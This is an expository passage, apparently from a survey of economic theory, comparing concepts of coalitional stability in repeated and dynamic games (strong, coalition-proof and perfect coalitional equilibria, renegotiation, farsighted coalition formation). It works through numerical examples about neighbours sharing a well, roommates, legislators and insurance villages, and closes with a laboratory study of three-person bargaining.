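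Even imperfect evidence about effort can help. Suppose an investigation finds with probability $e$ that the worker worked, and future workers take his complaint seriously only if it does so. In the numerical example, if $\delta\ge 2/3$, the employer's best equilibrium then has effort 1/2 and gives her 1/4 per period. That is half of what she gets with honest messages, because she has to pay the worker extra to keep him from shirking.

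Evidence about payments usually doesn't help, because it can't show whether the worker deserved the money. But seeing the payment was enough to split the firm and its suppliers, because outsiders already knew that the pair had broken away and only needed to know which partner was exposed.

Lasting relationships help too. Suppose a good relationship is worth $d$ more than a bad one to both the worker and the employer. They can lose this value if the worker shirks or if the employer doesn't pay for good work. The employer can also keep it as a reward for refusing to pay a shirker. Each of these three incentives adds $d$ to the cost of effort that the relationship can support, so the limit is $3d$. In the example, full effort costs 1/2, so it requires $d\ge 1/6$ and sufficient patience.

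### Payments that outsiders sometimes discover

Ali and Liu's theorems cover payments that are either fully visible or completely hidden, whereas many real side payments have some chance of coming to light. The firm's example gives a rough idea of what might happen in between. Suppose outsiders learn how the pair shared the money with probability $q$. If they do, they respond as in the public case, and otherwise they ignore the block. The firm still refuses any deal that gives it less than 4 today. If it takes at least 4, supplier 1 gets at most

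$$6(1-\delta)+3\delta(1-q),$$

which is no more than the planned 3 if $\delta(1+q)\ge 1$. With $\delta=2/3$, the division (4, 3, 3) survives if outsiders discover at least half of all secret payments. With $\delta=0.99$, a discovery rate of about 1% is enough. In this example, then, the collapse to the core for very patient players depends on nearly perfect secrecy.

The calculation assumes that the pair can't affect $q$, although the pair would have a strong incentive to hide the money better. A group may also be able to choose which members risk exposure. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) considers groups whose members hold shares of a secret and might leak it together. Like Ali and Liu's groups with secret payments, each coalition acts as a single player that divides its gains internally. If an investigation exposes only the members whose shares were used, the coalition could leak through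 the smallest subset that can reveal the secret and divide the proceeds among all its members. The penalty for that subset alone would then have to deter the whole coalition.

Side payments can also support cooperation when players have only imperfect, private information about each other's behaviour. Chan and Zhang show in *Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals* that patient players who can communicate and pay each other can come close to the efficient outcome. Their result requires, among other conditions, that each player observe her own payoff and that the stage game have only one efficient outcome. Secret price cuts, in which a cartel member privately offers customers a better deal, motivated this line of research. Such a cut is a hidden agreement between a seller and a buyer, so a full account would have to combine imperfect information about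 behaviour with partly hidden payments inside a breakaway group.

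## Does it matter what members of a breakaway group can promise each other?

Bella won't leave Ann for a month with Carol, because Carol will then move on to Ann. A side payment could make up for that loss, and so could a promise from Carol to stay, if Bella could rely on it. Economists' assumptions about such promises range from members of a breakaway group being able to bind themselves for the rest of the game to their being able to cheat each other before they have done anything together. Perfect coalitional equilibrium lies between these extremes, since a group can agree on today's action but not on any later one.

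### Three neighbours and a shared well

Three neighbours decide each month whether to contribute to the upkeep of a well. A contribution costs 4 and gives each neighbour, including the contributor, a benefit of 3.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | | 0 |

A neighbour who skips saves 4 and loses only 3, so skipping is a dominant strategy. But if nobody contributes, any two neighbours would gain by contributing together. The core of the one-month game is therefore empty.

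Now suppose they face this choice every month with $\delta=0.8$. They might follow one of these plans:

- **Grim trigger.** Everyone contributes until somebody skips. After that, nobody ever contributes again.
- **One-month penalty.** Everyone contributes. If one neighbour skips when she shouldn't, the person living to her left gets the next month off while the other two contribute. Then everyone contributes again.
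- **Taking turns.** Each month one neighbour has the month off and the other two contribute. A neighbour who skips out of turn goes to the back of the queue.
- **No contributions.** Nobody ever contributes.

If a joint departure leaves no single culprit, the two middle plans carry on as if nothing had happened.

### Promises for the whole future

Aumann's strong equilibrium of 1959 gives breakaway groups the most power. A strategy profile $s$ is a strong equilibrium if there is no coalition $C$ with a joint strategy $s'_C$ such that

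$$U_i(s'_C, s_{-C})>U_i(s)\quad\text{for every } i\in C.$$

In a repeated game, $s'_C$ covers every future month, so the members can promise each other anything they are able to do.

Grim trigger passes this test. A neighbour who skips gets 6 once and then 0, a discounted average of 1.2 instead of 5. Two neighbours can never get more than 10 between them in a month, and three can never get more than 15, which are the totals they already get. Taking turns fails because it gives the neighbours discounted averages of 3.64, 3.31 and 3.05, depending on their places in the queue, so all three would sign a pact to contribute every month and get 5 each.

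Grim trigger passes Aumann's test only because the test applies at the start of the game. Once somebody has skipped a contribution, all three players would rather make a new pact than go without contributions forever. Rubinstein's strong perfect equilibrium of 1980 applies the test after every history, which rules out grim trigger. All the players together also count as a coalition, so a punishment fails the test if some other course of play would be better for everyone.

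The one-month penalty meets this stricter requirement. The neighbour with the month off gets 6, so she would object to cancelling the penalty and getting 5. She and one of the contributors also can't find a long-run schedule that is better for both of them, because the sum of three times her payoff and the contributor's payoff is at most 20 in any month, and the plan already gives them 20. A neighbour who skips gains 1 this month and loses 3 next month, so the penalty deters her if $\delta\ge 1/3$.

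Both concepts allow promises that nobody would want to keep. If the neighbours replaced taking turns with a pact to contribute forever, each could gain 1 in any month by breaking it. Ali and Liu make this objection to how Aumann and Rubinstein treat long-term plans. Assuming that members will keep such promises is reasonable when a court will enforce the pact, or when partners merge their businesses and can't easily separate. Strong perfect equilibrium is also useful as a safety test. Any plan that passes it is also a perfect coalitional equilibrium, because a one-month pact followed by a return to the plan is one of the long-run strategies the group could have chosen.

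### Promises for one month

With one-month agreements, taking turns becomes stable, even though everyone would prefer that all three contribute every month. Suppose the two contributors ask the third neighbour to give up her month off. She would get 5 instead of 6, and her place in the queue would stay the same, so she refuses. Next month somebody else has the month off and refuses for the same reason. Each would agree if the others could promise to give up their months off too, but a one-month agreement can't include that promise.

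A contributor could skip out of turn and get 3 instead of 2, but she would then wait longer for her month off. The longer wait deters her if $\delta$ is at least about 0.77.

Grim trigger fails as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. A plan of no contributions fails for the same reason, because a pact to contribute for one month would raise everyone's payoff from 0 to 5.

This middle position suits groups that can hold each other to a single joint act, such as two people signing a one-month lease or parties voting together on a bill by open roll call. No member can secretly back out of the current lease or vote, but the group can't commit to the next one.

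### Partners who may cheat each other at once

The pact to contribute for one month still relies on some trust, since each neighbour would gain by skipping while the others kept their word. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston removed this trust in 1987. Their coalition-proof equilibrium counts a joint deviation as a threat only if no smaller group of the deviators would want to deviate again. The definition builds up from small groups to large ones:

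1. In a game with one player, an action is coalition-proof if it is her best action.
2. In a larger game, a combination of actions is self-enforcing if the part played by every smaller group is coalition-proof when everyone else's actions stay fixed.
3. A self-enforcing combination is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing combination is better for everyone.

In a single month, the neighbours have no strong equilibrium, but the outcome in which nobody contributes is coalition-proof. Any agreement to contribute would fail because each member would skip their contribution.

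Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston defined their concept for games that happen once or end after a fixed number of periods. Ali and Liu extend it to endless games by applying it after every history $h$ to a one-period game with the payoffs

$$V_i(a)=(1-\delta)\,v_i(a)+\delta\,U_i(h,a\mid\sigma).$$

Player $i$'s payoff combines what she gets today with what she gets later under the plan $\sigma$. If the planned actions are always coalition-proof in the game with these payoffs, the plan is a perfect coalition-proof equilibrium.

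Grim trigger passes this test because, once somebody has skipped a contribution, nothing the neighbours do today changes their future. Any pact to contribute therefore collapses, just as it would if the game lasted only one month. The following table compares all four tests at $\delta=0.8$.

| Equilibrium | What a group can promise | Grim trigger | One-month penalty | Taking turns | No contributions |
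|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | anything, but only at the start | stable | stable | unstable | unstable |
| Strong perfect | anything, after any history | unstable | stable | unstable | unstable |
| Perfect coalitional | this month's actions | unstable | stable | stable | unstable |
| Perfect coalition-proof | actions that no smaller group would abandon | stable | stable | stable | stable |

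Every perfect coalitional equilibrium is also perfect coalition-proof, because the second test rules out some of the blocks that could upset a plan. The table shows that the reverse isn't true, but Ali and Liu prove that both concepts support the same payoffs as $\delta$ approaches 1.

This is because the extra test protects a plan only when the breakaway group's members have different interests. Players with equivalent utilities never want to cheat each other, so they can secure the same minimum payoff under either concept. Groups with different interests are easy to split by punishing one member, even without the test. For the neighbours, the minimum is 0 under both concepts, and very patient neighbours can get stuck at payoffs just above 0 even when group members cannot cheat each other.

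The choice still matters for less patient players. At $\delta=0$ the neighbours have no perfect coalitional equilibrium, but not contributing remains coalition-proof. The choice also matters for predicting behaviour, because grim trigger is a simple and familiar way to sustain cooperation and only some of these tests allow it.

Coalition-proofness fits pledges that people carry out separately and in private, such as cartel quotas or promises about a secret ballot. But it covers only betrayals within the breakaway group. Carol's move from Bella to Ann involves an outsider, so the extra test would not detect it.

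### What if nobody knows how the others will react?

All four tests assume that a breakaway group knows exactly what will follow if it deviates. Joseph Greenberg dropped this assumption in 1989. In his theory, a standard of behaviour lists the acceptable courses of play after each history. There may be many, and the group doesn't know which one will follow its deviation. It deviates only if every member would gain under all of them. Greenberg calls this caution conservative.

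A conservative stable standard of behaviour allows every course of play from which no coalition would deviate on these terms, and no others. It is nondiscriminating if it allows the same continuations after every history.

Suppose a neighbour is thinking of skipping out of turn. Some acceptable continuations might give her the next month off, while others might put her at the back of the queue. She contributes if at least one of them would leave her worse off than not skipping.

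Greenberg showed that when only individuals can deviate, the largest nondiscriminating standard consists of all the courses of play that subgame-perfect equilibria produce. For coalitions, Greenberg gave only an example with common interests. In *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium*, Ali and Liu (2026) give the general result for repeated games in which each player chooses her own action. At any discount factor, the set of courses that perfect coalitional equilibria produce is a nondiscriminating standard that contains all the others.

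The proof links Greenberg's caution to the scapegoat method. Let $z^j$ be the acceptable course of play that is worst for player $j$. A course $x$ is safe from coalition $C$ if, whenever and however $C$ might deviate, at least one member $j$ has

$$U_j(x)\ \ge\ U_j(x \text{ until } C \text{ deviates, then the deviation, then } z^j).$$

In Greenberg's theory, this member holds back because $z^j$ might follow, whereas in a perfect coalitional equilibrium she does so because the plan makes her the scapegoat and $z^j$ will follow. Ali and Liu show that a worst course always exists for each player, and that these courses, one per player, are enough to enforce anything a perfect coalitional equilibrium can achieve.

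So caution can deter players from blocking even if they don't agree on exactly what would happen afterwards. This makes the theory more plausible for loose groups without formal rules. But the players have to be extremely cautious. A pair that thought the worst continuation had only a small chance might well take the risk, and the equivalence doesn't cover that case.

### Replacing the plan itself

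The neighbours who take turns are stuck with their plan only as long as they treat it as fixed. If all three switched to the one-month penalty, each would get 5 from then on. They wouldn't need a court to enforce the new plan, because none of them would gain by breaking it.

This is renegotiation, which Ali and Liu treat as a separate question from blocking. Early work, including two 1989 papers, one by Bernheim and Ray and one by Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, mainly considers all the players renegotiating together. Grim trigger is vulnerable to this because everyone would rather restart the plan after a lapse. The one-month penalty avoids the problem because the neighbour who gets the month off wants to keep it.

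Renegotiation is hardest to rule out when the same people meet regularly and can talk about the whole future. It is less plausible for a small breakaway group that would need outsiders to change their expectations too. Two of three neighbours can agree on a new plan, but it won't work if the third keeps following the old one.

Miller and Watson study a case in which a small group does have this power. A fixed coalition of insiders negotiates, and its agreements guide everyone's behaviour, including that of outsiders who have no seat at the table. Each period has four steps:

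1. With probability $\rho$, the insiders get a chance to negotiate how everyone will behave from then on.
2. Players can make voluntary transfers.
3. Everyone chooses an action.
4. Players can make further voluntary payments.

The insiders can't force anybody to comply, so an agreement works only if no player gains by breaking it alone. Miller and Watson also assume that the insiders won't choose a continuation if another workable one would be better for all of them.

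If the insiders negotiate only once, at the start, they can make lasting threats and keep everything except the lowest payoff each outsider would get in any equilibrium. If they may negotiate again, their promises and threats to outsiders expire at the next negotiation. Suppose they promise to reward an outsider next year for making an effort this year. By next year the effort is in the past, and the insiders will choose whatever is best for themselves, so she can expect the same payoff whether or not she made the effort.

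Promises among insiders can last longer. Rewarding one insider at another's expense leaves their combined payoff unchanged, so they have no shared reason to cancel the reward. Insiders can therefore discipline each other over many periods, while an outsider responds only to incentives that take effect before the next negotiation. Miller and Watson prove this for all games in their model if insiders can extort payments from outsiders. If they cannot, the proof requires conditions on the shape of the payoffs that are common in applied work.

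Miller and Watson's main example is a climate treaty. In a version with three equal nations, two are insiders, who have equal bargaining power and negotiate every period. Each nation's benefit is the total effort of all three, and its cost is the square of its own effort. Without an agreement, each makes an effort of 0.5. Their formulas give the following results for $\delta=0.8$.

| | Effort | Payment | Payoff |
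|---|---|---|---|
| Each nation without a treaty | 0.5 | none | 1.25 |
| Each insider | 1 | pays 0.5 | 2 |
| The outsider | 1.5 | receives 1 | 2.25 |

The outsider could gain 1 by reducing its effort to 0.5, so a payment of 1 at the end of the period is just enough to prevent this. The insiders pay because an insider that refused would get a worse deal at the next negotiation. They ask more of the outsider than of themselves because it already has its own reasons to make some effort, so they only have to cover the rest of the cost.

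Miller and Watson state that insiders also get higher payoffs than outsiders. In this three-nation case, their formulas imply that this is true only if $\delta$ is below 4/7 (about 0.57). More patient insiders can sustain more effort, and the outsider benefits from that effort without sharing the burden. A nation might then prefer to stay outside the treaty unless joining would change the others' behaviour enough. Miller and Watson leave the question of how the coalition grows to future work.

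The model fits treaties with regular summits, and firms in which a few managing partners set the terms for everyone else. It fits less well when outsiders can form a rival coalition, because the negotiating group in the model never changes.

### Breakaway groups that start their own arrangement

Most research on renegotiation doesn't allow a subgroup to leave and write a new plan for itself. Ali and Liu name two exceptions, both about people who insure each other without formal contracts. In *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (2003), Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray consider groups in which members with good incomes help those with bad ones. A subgroup can leave and share risk on its own, but its new arrangement must pass the same stability test as the original. They find that the threat of subgroups leaving limits how large a stable group can be.

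In an example village of ten households, each household's monthly harvest is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, and consuming $c$ gives it a utility of $c-c^2/4$. A household's expected utility is 0.5 alone, 0.7 if it shares equally in a group of five, and 0.725 if it shares equally in a group of ten. Most of the benefit of insurance therefore comes from the first few partners.

Suppose $\delta=0.9$ and five households have a good harvest. Sharing with the whole village leaves each of them with 1 to consume and a utility of 0.75. If the five leave together and keep their harvests, each has a utility of 1 this month, a gain of 0.25. From then on each loses 0.025 a month, which is worth 0.225 today. The gain is larger than the loss, so they leave. A single household would stay, because living alone would lower its utility by 0.225 in every later month, a loss worth 2.025 today.

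The breakaway five can also trust their new group to last because, by the same calculation, no smaller group of them would gain by leaving and sharing equally among themselves. The village might keep the five by asking for less help after good harvests, but it would provide less insurance. Greater patience would also keep them, since at $\delta=0.99$ the loss from leaving is worth about 2.5 today.

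This breakaway differs from the one in perfect coalitional equilibrium because the five households also decide what they do after they leave. The village can only threaten to exclude them from an insurance pool they hardly need. This kind of breakaway seems the better description when a group can withdraw completely and has little to fear from those it leaves behind, as when a mutual aid society splits in two. It would describe the roommates poorly, since Bella and Carol can't stop Ann from tempting Carol away.

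More trust among the members then makes it easier to form a group, but it also makes it easier for some of them to leave and form another. Harold Cole, Dirk Krueger, George Mailath and Yena Park examine both effects in *Trust in Risk Sharing* (2024), where trust means a belief in future cooperation. In the village, if the five lucky households did not trust each other to share after the next harvest, each would expect to end up alone, so all five would stay.

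## What changes when today's agreement is tomorrow's starting point?

After five of ten households leave a village's insurance pool, the other five can't restore the old pool unless those who left agree to return. Their departure changes what everyone can do next. Repeated games leave out such effects, but in other models each coalition's move determines the state from which the next coalition starts.

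### The prediction problem

Whether a coalition gains by blocking depends on the blocks that follow. Economists call this the prediction problem. Ray and Vohra illustrate it with small games. In one, two players start in state $a$, where each gets 1. Player 1 can move to state $b$, where both get 0, and player 2 can then move to $c$ or $d$.

| | Payoffs at $c$ | Payoffs at $d$ | Player 2 goes to | Should player 1 leave $a$? |
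|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 20 | $d$ | no |
| Version 2 | 10, 20 | 0, 10 | $c$ | yes |

The core includes $a$ in both versions, because it considers only player 1's immediate drop from 1 to 0.

In 1994 Michael Chwe proposed a farsighted test that still doesn't model time. It considers chains of moves in which every coalition that moves prefers the end of the chain to the state it leaves. Chwe's largest consistent set keeps a state if every move away from it could lead, directly or through such a chain, to another state in the set that leaves at least one of the original movers no better off. This test keeps $a$ in both versions because player 1 might end up at $d$. But in version 2, player 2 would choose $c$, so player 1 has no reason to fear $d$. John Harsanyi's farsighted stable set, an older and more optimistic concept, rejects $a$ in both versions because player 1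 might end up at $c$. Rejecting $a$ is wrong in version 1.

Both concepts consider which continuations are possible, but player 1 needs to know which one will happen.

### A process with one shared forecast

*Coalition formation as a dynamic process* (Konishi and Ray, 2003) builds a forecast into its model. The set of states is finite, and a state can be a coalition structure with everyone's payoffs or a list of everyone's actions. In state $x$, player $i$ gets $u_i(x)$ for one period, and each coalition $S$ can move to any state in the set $F_S(x)$. Agreements bind for one period, after which the current state is only the starting point for the next negotiation.

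A process of coalition formation specifies the probability $p(x,y)$ of going from state $x$ to state $y$. Player $i$'s value in state $x$ is then

$$v_i(x)=(1-\delta)\,u_i(x)+\delta\sum_y p(x,y)\,v_i(y),$$

which combines her current payoff with the discounted expected value of the next state. (Konishi and Ray omit the factor $1-\delta$, which changes only the units.)

The process is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

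- A coalition moves from $x$ to $y$ only if it has the power to do so, each member's value at $y$ is at least as high as at $x$, and no other move open to the coalition is better for all its members.
- If some coalition has a move that would make all its members strictly better off, the state must change, and at least one such move must have a positive probability.

Since $v_i(x)$ accounts for all later moves, a coalition in effect compares moving now with leaving things as they are for one more period. Everyone forecasts with the same probabilities, which must match what coalitions want to do given those forecasts.

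### The roommates without memory

One of Konishi and Ray's examples is a roommate problem with three states, one for each pairing. Only the tempted pair can move. With Ann, Bella and Carol's payoffs and $\delta=0.9$, the tempted pair moves every month, which gives these values:

| State | Ann | Bella | Carol | Who moves in together next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bella share | 2.037 | 2.033 | 1.930 | Bella and Carol |
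| Bella and Carol share | 1.930 | 2.037 | 2.033 | Ann and Carol |
| Ann and Carol share | 2.033 | 1.930 | 2.037 | Ann and Bella |

For example, Ann's value when she shares with Bella is $0.1\times 3+0.9\times 1.930=2.037$. By leaving Ann for Carol, Bella raises her own value from 2.033 to 2.037. The gain is small because she gets her favourite roommate a month sooner but is also alone a month sooner.

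The cycle can slow down if second choices are better. Let $\alpha$ be the position of a second choice on a scale from 0 (living alone) to 1 (living with one's favourite). Konishi and Ray show that the tempted pair always moves if $\alpha\le 1/(1+\delta)$, and otherwise moves each period with probability

$$p=\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)}{\delta(2\alpha-1)}.$$

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the pair always moves, however patient the roommates are. If a second choice is worth 2.2 instead of 2, $\alpha$ is 0.6. The probability of moving is then 2/9 at $\delta=0.9$, so a pairing lasts 4.5 months on average. At $\delta=0.99$ it lasts about 50 months. The moves have to be random here because Bella would rather wait if everyone always moved, but would rather leave Ann if nobody else ever moved. At the equilibrium probability, she is indifferent between waiting and leaving.

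No pairing can last forever in this model, even though Ann and Bella could share permanently in Ali and Liu's repeated game. Suppose everyone expected Ann and Bella to stay together whenever they shared. Then whenever Ann and Carol shared, Ann and Bella would move in together, since both would gain permanently. If Carol were sharing with Bella and left for Ann, she would therefore get 3 for a month and then live alone forever, so at $\delta=0.9$ she would stay with Bella. But then Bella and Carol's pairing would be permanent too, and both would gain by moving in together when Ann and Bella were sharing. This contradicts the assumption that Ann and Bella would stay together. Konishi and Ray rule out a permanent pairing for less patient players as well.

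### Where the process can end up

Konishi and Ray prove that an equilibrium process exists for any finite set of states and any discount factors below 1. As in the roommates example, the process may have to be random and may never settle. When it settles, its limit states are those it never leaves after reaching them.

The clearest results apply when a coalition's possible payoffs don't depend on how outsiders are grouped. If players are patient enough and a process without randomness always ends in the same state, that state is in the core. Conversely, such a process can lead to any state in a slightly stricter version of the core, where no coalition can make some of its members better off without making others worse off.

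The reasoning can differ from the core's, however, even when the conclusion is the same. In one of their examples, three players have these payoffs:

| Who is together | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Any other division | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row is in the core. The first row is not, because players 1 and 2 would break away to get 3 each. But a farsighted player 1 can see that player 2 would then leave to join player 3. In Konishi and Ray's process, player 2 instead leaves the group of three alone and gets 0 for one period. That also reduces player 3's payoff to 0, so player 3 will accept a partnership that pays 1. Player 2 then gets 4 in every later period, so leaving is worthwhile if $4\delta\ge 2$.

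If a process has several limit states, they may lie outside the core and may be inefficient. Another example has two players and four states in a circle:

| State | Payoffs | Who can move | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2, 0 | both together | east |
| East | 6, 1 | player 2 | south |
| South | 0, 2 | both together | west |
| West | 1, 6 | player 1 | north |

If $\delta$ exceeds 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which the players stay at north or south forever. They stay at north because, if they moved to east, player 2 would go on to south and player 1 would get 6 once and then 0. If they agreed to leave both north and south, they could keep going around the circle, and very patient players would average about 2.25 each. But when the two players form a coalition at north, they can't commit to what they will do at south. Going around the circle is also an equilibrium for patient players,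 so the result depends on which of the two they expect.

Konishi and Ray also show that if players are patient enough and a process without randomness always settles somewhere, all its limit states are in Chwe's largest consistent set. But some states in that set are not limit states. Suppose three players get 2 each under an agreement that either player 3 alone, or players 1 and 2 together, can end. Everyone then gets 0 until either player 2 chooses a permanent outcome of $(6,6,0)$ or players 1 and 3 together choose a permanent outcome of $(1,0,6)$. The agreement passes Chwe's test because players 1 and 2 may fear that ending it will lead to $(1,0,6)$, while player 3 may fear $(6,6,0)$.

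Suppose the players share one forecast, in which $(6,6,0)$ has probability $q$. If we ignore the brief period at 0, players 1 and 2 both gain by ending the agreement when $q>1/3$, and player 3 gains by ending it when $q<2/3$. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the two fears can't both be strong enough to make very patient players keep the agreement.

### Why a policy that everyone prefers may not last

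Gomes and Jehiel (2004), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, find that side payments may not fix such problems if players can't sign long-term contracts, even though players who gain from an efficient outcome could compensate the rest. In each period of their model, a randomly chosen player proposes a new state and side payments to some group. The proposal takes effect if the group has the power to make the move and all its members accept. Otherwise the current state continues.

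In their voting example, any two of three legislators can change the policy:

| Policy | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Everybody prefers D to each of the other policies. If $\delta$ is below 0.46, the legislators adopt D and keep it. But suppose they are very patient and everyone expects an immediate return to D after any change. Legislators 1 and 2 could then gain by switching to A. They would lose 0.7 between them for one period, but legislator 3 would fall from 1.6 to 0 and would pay to get D back. Returning to D adds 2.3 to the total, and whoever makes the proposal can claim all of it. Since that person is legislator 1 or 2 with probability 2/3, the pair's expected value at A is about

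$$2.5+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2.3=4.03,$$

compared with 3.2 if they keep D. So the expectation that D will last defeats itself.

Once the legislators have left D, they don't return to it. Each pair prefers to switch to another policy that hurts the one left out. In the equilibrium that Gomes and Jehiel calculate for $\delta=0.9$, the legislature cycles among A, B and C, and each legislator averages about 0.83 instead of 1.6. A standstill can also be inefficient. In their example of an asset with three possible owners, player 2 won't sell to player 1, who values it more, because player 1 would resell it to player 3, whose ownership harms player 2.

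Gomes and Jehiel trace both problems to harm that a group can impose on players whose consent it doesn't need. They call a state negative-externality-free if, for every player $i$, no series of moves made without $i$'s consent can lead to a state where $i$'s payoff is lower. If an efficient state has this property, patient players reach it and stay there, or lose almost nothing compared with doing so. If no efficient state has it, then except in special cases, inefficiency persists for some probabilities of being selected to propose.

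Policy D would pass the test if leaving it required unanimous consent. Starting the legislature at D would not help because, for almost all payoffs, the starting state doesn't affect what very patient players do in the long run. Gomes and Jehiel therefore recommend reforming the rules for changing policy instead of choosing a better starting point. Long-term contracts would also solve the problem, but legislators can rarely bind future legislatures.

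### How memory lets a process settle

In Konishi and Ray's processes, the next move depends on the current state but not on how the players got there. Vartiainen (2010), in *Dynamic Coalitional Equilibrium*, lets it depend on that history too and proves that an equilibrium without randomness or endless cycles then always exists if the set of outcomes is finite. Here, the players negotiate until no coalition changes the current proposal, and they care only about the final outcome.

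The roommates need to remember only whether the current pairing is settled or unsettled. If a pair breaks up a settled pairing, the new one is unsettled. The next tempted pair then breaks up the unsettled pairing, and the one they form is settled.

Suppose Ann and Bella's pairing is settled. If Bella left for Carol, Carol would then leave for Ann, because otherwise the negotiations would end with Carol in her second-best pairing. Ann and Carol would stay together and Bella would end up alone, so Bella doesn't leave Ann. Settled and temporary pairings have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible with three states. If each pairing has both a settled and a temporary version, there are six states and they can alternate.

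The agreement that pays three players 2 each can also survive if players remember who ended it. If players 1 and 2 end it, players 1 and 3 can respond by choosing $(1,0,6)$. If player 3 ends it, player 2 can choose $(6,6,0)$. Everyone now shares one forecast, which depends on who broke the agreement. This is close to punishing a designated member in a repeated game.

Vartiainen shows that, even with memory, final outcomes are limited to those in Chwe's largest consistent set, and gives a procedure that finds all possible final outcomes in a finite number of steps. In one of Vartiainen's examples, every equilibrium leads only to inefficient outcomes.

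### When past shares change what a coalition is worth

A coalition's opportunities can also depend on how its members divided earlier income. For example, a firm that received little last year may have been unable to maintain its machines, so any coalition it joins this year will produce less. Lehrer and Scarsini study such games in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2018). Each period, the current coalition divides its income, and the division determines how much that coalition and each of its subgroups will be worth in the next period.

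A subgroup can leave at any time and form its own game. It can split again later, but it can't admit outsiders or rejoin the people it left. This rules out moves like Carol's from Bella to Ann and makes each departure permanent, although the group that leaves may be temporary.

Let $x_t(S)$ be the total share of coalition $S$ in period $t$. A sequence of divisions is in the stable core if, for every coalition $S$ and every time $h$,

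$$\sum_{t\ge h}\delta^{t-h}x_t(S)\ \ge\ \sum_{t\ge h}\delta^{t-h}z_t(S)$$

for every sequence $z$ that $S$ could achieve by leaving at time $h$. In other words, no group could ever increase its members' combined discounted income by leaving.

In Lehrer and Scarsini's majority game, the stable core differs from the core of a single period. Three players have 1 to divide each period, and any two of them have a worth of 1 within the group. As with three voters dividing a dollar, no division is in the one-period core. But a pair that leaves has at most 1/4 to share in its first period, and its income falls by three quarters in each period after that. At $\delta=0.9$, the pair's discounted average is about 0.03, compared with the 2/3 it would get by staying under an equal division. A single player who leaves gets nothing, so the equal division is in the stable core. This holds at any discount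 factor.

The stable core assumes that a group that leaves will stay together. Suppose four partners earn 1 each per month, and three of them could leave and earn 3.3 between them. After a month of working as a trio, any two of them would know enough to earn 2.4 without the third. To keep every pair from leaving, the trio would have to give each pair at least 2.4, which requires a total of at least 3.6. It has only 3.3, so a pair would soon leave. The sequence of divisions a group would leave for is a credible threat only if no smaller group would abandon it in turn.

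This example works only if the coalitions' worths change. Konishi and Ray note that when each coalition's worth is fixed, asking whether subgroups would abandon a block yields the ordinary core.

Lehrer and Scarsini build this concern into the credible core. A central planner has a rule for dividing income after every history, including histories in which some group has left. The rule is in the credible core if, after each history, the sequence it produces is in the stable core for the players who are still together. Taken literally, this definition is stricter than the idea behind it. The trio's own plan must pass the test, but the trio's 3.3 is still a reason to reject the four partners' original arrangement, even though it is unsustainable.

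We can check whether a rule is in the credible core by considering only groups that leave, choose one division themselves and then follow the planner's rule. A similar shortcut can fail for coalitions in Konishi and Ray's four-state circle, because two players may both gain from a series of moves even though no single move helps both. The shortcut works for Lehrer and Scarsini because they judge a group by its members' total income, so the group acts like one player.

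### What remains if nobody remembers the past

In a purely repeated game, a block affects later periods only by changing what players expect each other to do. If everyone forgot the past, each period would be the same one-period problem. Only outcomes in the one-period core would then be stable, and the prisoner's dilemma would have no stable outcomes.

When actions stay in place until somebody changes them, patient players can cooperate without remembering anything, because the current actions determine everyone's next move. In Ali and Liu's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2. In one of Konishi and Ray's equilibria, if one player defects, the other defects next, and once both are defecting, they agree to cooperate again. A defector therefore gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2, so she is deterred if $3\le 2+2\delta$, or $\delta\ge 1/2$.

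This protection depends on the payoffs. In another of their examples, each player gets 1 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −6. No equilibrium process keeps these players cooperating, because a defector gains 2 immediately and loses only 1 in the next period. Each player also has reason to defect before the other does.

Expectations still matter when moves change the state, as in the game where players can stay at north or keep going around the circle. But some consequences of a breakaway don't depend on expectations. For example, a pair that leaves Lehrer and Scarsini's majority game loses most of its income even if everyone forgives it.

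## How do people and AI agents form and break coalitions in repeated play?

When three voters divide a dollar by majority rule in a single vote, some majority can always do better by switching to another division (the core is empty). If they vote repeatedly and are patient, almost any division can last, according to the theory of repeated play. Tremewan and Vanberg (2016) gave 72 people in Vienna a version of this problem in *The dynamics of coalition formation* and recorded how often they changed partners.

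### Three people and twelve points a second

In each game, three people had 12 points to divide every second. Each person clicked on a map of possible divisions, and they received that second's points only if at least two of them had picked the same spot. Anyone could switch spots at any time. A game ended when the group had collected 360 points, which took 30 seconds of agreement. Everyone played 20 games with changing partners and earned money from one of them, chosen at random. There were 480 games in all. The table covers the last ten games.

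| Division of the 12 points | Share of time | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 6.34 seconds |
| 6, 6, 0 | 31% | 2.01 seconds |
| Uneven, one person gets nothing | 35% | 1.55 seconds |
| Uneven, everyone gets something | 14% | 1.40 seconds |

Pairs shut out the third person two-thirds of the time, but their deals rarely lasted. A pair splitting the points 6–6 had a 52% chance of still doing so a second later. The outsider had nothing to lose and could gain by offering one of the two a better deal. About a quarter of changes to a 6–6 split only moved points within the pair. In 58% of changes, the outsider formed a new pair with one of the two, and the person who switched got more than 6 points in about half of these new deals. When the split was uneven, the outsider most often teamed up with whoever was getting less.

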